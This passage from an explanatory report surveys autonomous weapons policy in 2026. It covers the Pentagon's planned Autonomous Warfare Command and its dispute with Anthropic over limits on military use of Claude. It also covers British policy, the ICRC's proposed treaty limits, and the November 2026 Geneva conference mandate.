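Two days later, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should begin work by 1 October 2027, that its mission is to build and sustain affordable uncrewed forces quickly, and that Congress must authorise its creation. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says that the president could set up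 the command under existing law and then notify Congress, but that its special budget and purchasing powers may need legislation. Support in Congress looked uncertain in December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The announced mission does not change how much human control a weapon needs, although a command meant to field drones quickly will have an interest in short reviews.

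### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A supplier can also try to limit how a military uses its software. Early in 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic, whose language model Claude it was already using on classified networks, for "full, unrestricted access" to the company's models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the company was willing to adapt its terms but refused two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that today's most advanced AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power them. His stated objection could therefore lapse if the technology improved.

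The Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The official quoted by NOTUS justified this policy by saying that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for lawful use. The June memorandum adds an operational reason by ordering agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or prevent its use.

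Anthropic was trying to prevent a weapon running on unreliable software from attacking the wrong people, and the software's developer may know its weaknesses better than the buyer does. The Pentagon was trying to avoid building its plans around a system and then losing a battle because the supplier withdrew it. The Pentagon could add that its own directive requires testing before anyone fields an autonomous weapon, so it doesn't need a company to decide whether to field one. Anthropic could answer that tests miss rare failures, and that a commander can plan around a restriction he knows about in advance.

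The argument was also harder to settle because the directive does not use the term "fully autonomous weapon". Anthropic's restriction would cover some missile and drone defences if the term includes weapons that a person supervises, but it would be much narrower if the term means only weapons that nobody can stop. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude, or any comparable model, inside an autonomous weapon, so the two sides were arguing over a possible future use.

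Arms Control Today describes the Pentagon's response in February and March as "unprecedented coercive actions" against Anthropic, an American technology company. The department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company went to court. *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic was asking the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear its case.

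The government has since made such disputes riskier for suppliers. Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, assessed the June memorandum. The Council's summary says it requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use. The memorandum's own wording is broader, covering any repeated conduct inconsistent with its policies, but it allows temporary exceptions. A company that doubts its software is safe in a weapon can still refuse to sell it, but may lose its other government work.

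### British policy

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 policy paper from Britain's Ministry of Defence, called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This could mean people supervising an attack or setting limits beforehand. The paper gave the example of defending a ship against hypersonic missiles, when a person might react too slowly. Like the American directive, the policy avoids the delay that compulsory approval would cause and lets commanders decide how much human involvement a slower attack needs.

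The British government said that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. This is hard to check without a definition of such weapons. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt one, but the government declined in its 2024 reply. It argued then that existing humanitarian law was sufficient and a new treaty was unnecessary.

### What the Red Cross would prohibit

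According to A News, the ICRC wants a treaty that bans both autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. Since 2021 it has proposed limiting these other weapons to targets that are military by nature, restricting how long and how widely they operate, and keeping them away from places where civilians are present. It also wants people to supervise them and be able to intervene in time.

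The table compares the effects of this proposal and the American directive on four weapons.

| Weapon | Directive 3000.09 | ICRC proposal |
|---|---|---|
| **Cruise missile sent to a building that people chose** | No senior review | Not covered, because it is not autonomous |
| **Supervised ship's gun that fires at missiles** | No senior review, but testing and interface rules apply | Legal within limits on targets, time and place |
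| **Drone that attacks any enemy radar in an area** | Needs two senior approvals | Legal within the same limits, which would exclude places with civilians |
| **Supervised gun that fires automatically at people** | Needs two senior approvals | Prohibited |

Telling a farmer from a fighter is very difficult for software. The ban on targeting people would make this unnecessary, because a gun could not legally fire at either by itself. The ban would not protect soldiers inside a tank, which an autonomous weapon could still attack as an object.

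A ban on unpredictable weapons would be hard to apply because any complex system can surprise its users. States would need to agree on how much testing is needed to show that a weapon is predictable enough, and on who judges the results. A weapon that keeps learning after deployment would be a strong candidate for prohibition, since it may no longer behave as it did in testing.

Limits on time and place would reduce the harm from many failures, including lost links and misidentified targets, even if nobody discovered the cause. They would not address the problem in the first row of the table. The Minab strike, for example, would fall outside a treaty on autonomous weapons. Commanders would still have to check old intelligence and give reviewers enough time.

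### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026, at the end of a review conference in Geneva, the treaty's 128 parties gave a group of government experts two years to draw up an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding.

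The compromise disappointed the ICRC, which wanted a clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped such a treaty would be finished by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement remained possible.

According to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), nearly 100 countries pressed for a binding treaty, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. Nearly 100 countries would be about three-quarters of the convention's parties, but decisions require consensus, so a single government can block them. The ICRC cited a recent call by 163 states at the UN General Assembly to negotiate an instrument. That number overstates support for a treaty if some of those states would accept only voluntary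 rules.

Supporters of a treaty give practical and moral reasons. The ICRC warns of growing risks from weapons that use AI, and Guterres considers lethal autonomous weapons "morally repugnant". Human Rights Watch, another supporter, complained after the conference that governments were delaying a decision while the technology advanced.

The United States opposes new law on the grounds, also raised in earlier talks, that humanitarian law requires no particular form of human control and that more precise weapons could spare civilians. Russia and Israel have likewise argued that existing law is sufficient. This position has some force against a rule requiring approval for every shot, but it is weaker against limits on time, place and targets, because a precise weapon could operate within them and all three governments already accept that an attack must not be indiscriminate.

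Verification would be difficult even if every state signed. A software setting can determine whether a drone waits for approval or attacks by itself, and an inspector cannot see that setting from outside. The investigators in Zaporizhzhia had an unencrypted computer to examine, and they would have had much less evidence if it had been encrypted or destroyed. A treaty could require states to keep records of how they test and use their weapons, but a government that broke the treaty would have a strong reason to withhold those records.

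Voluntary rules could still help armed forces that want to follow them by setting common standards for interfaces, training and time limits. They would also help allies whose aircraft fly near each other's automatic defences. But a government that ignored the rules would not be breaking the law, and commanders under pressure could set them aside.

Countries that want binding rules could negotiate outside the convention, where no single country can block an agreement. Many countries did this in 1997 to ban anti-personnel landmines. The United States, Russia and Israel never joined that treaty, and in 2025 five European countries that border Russia decided to leave it.
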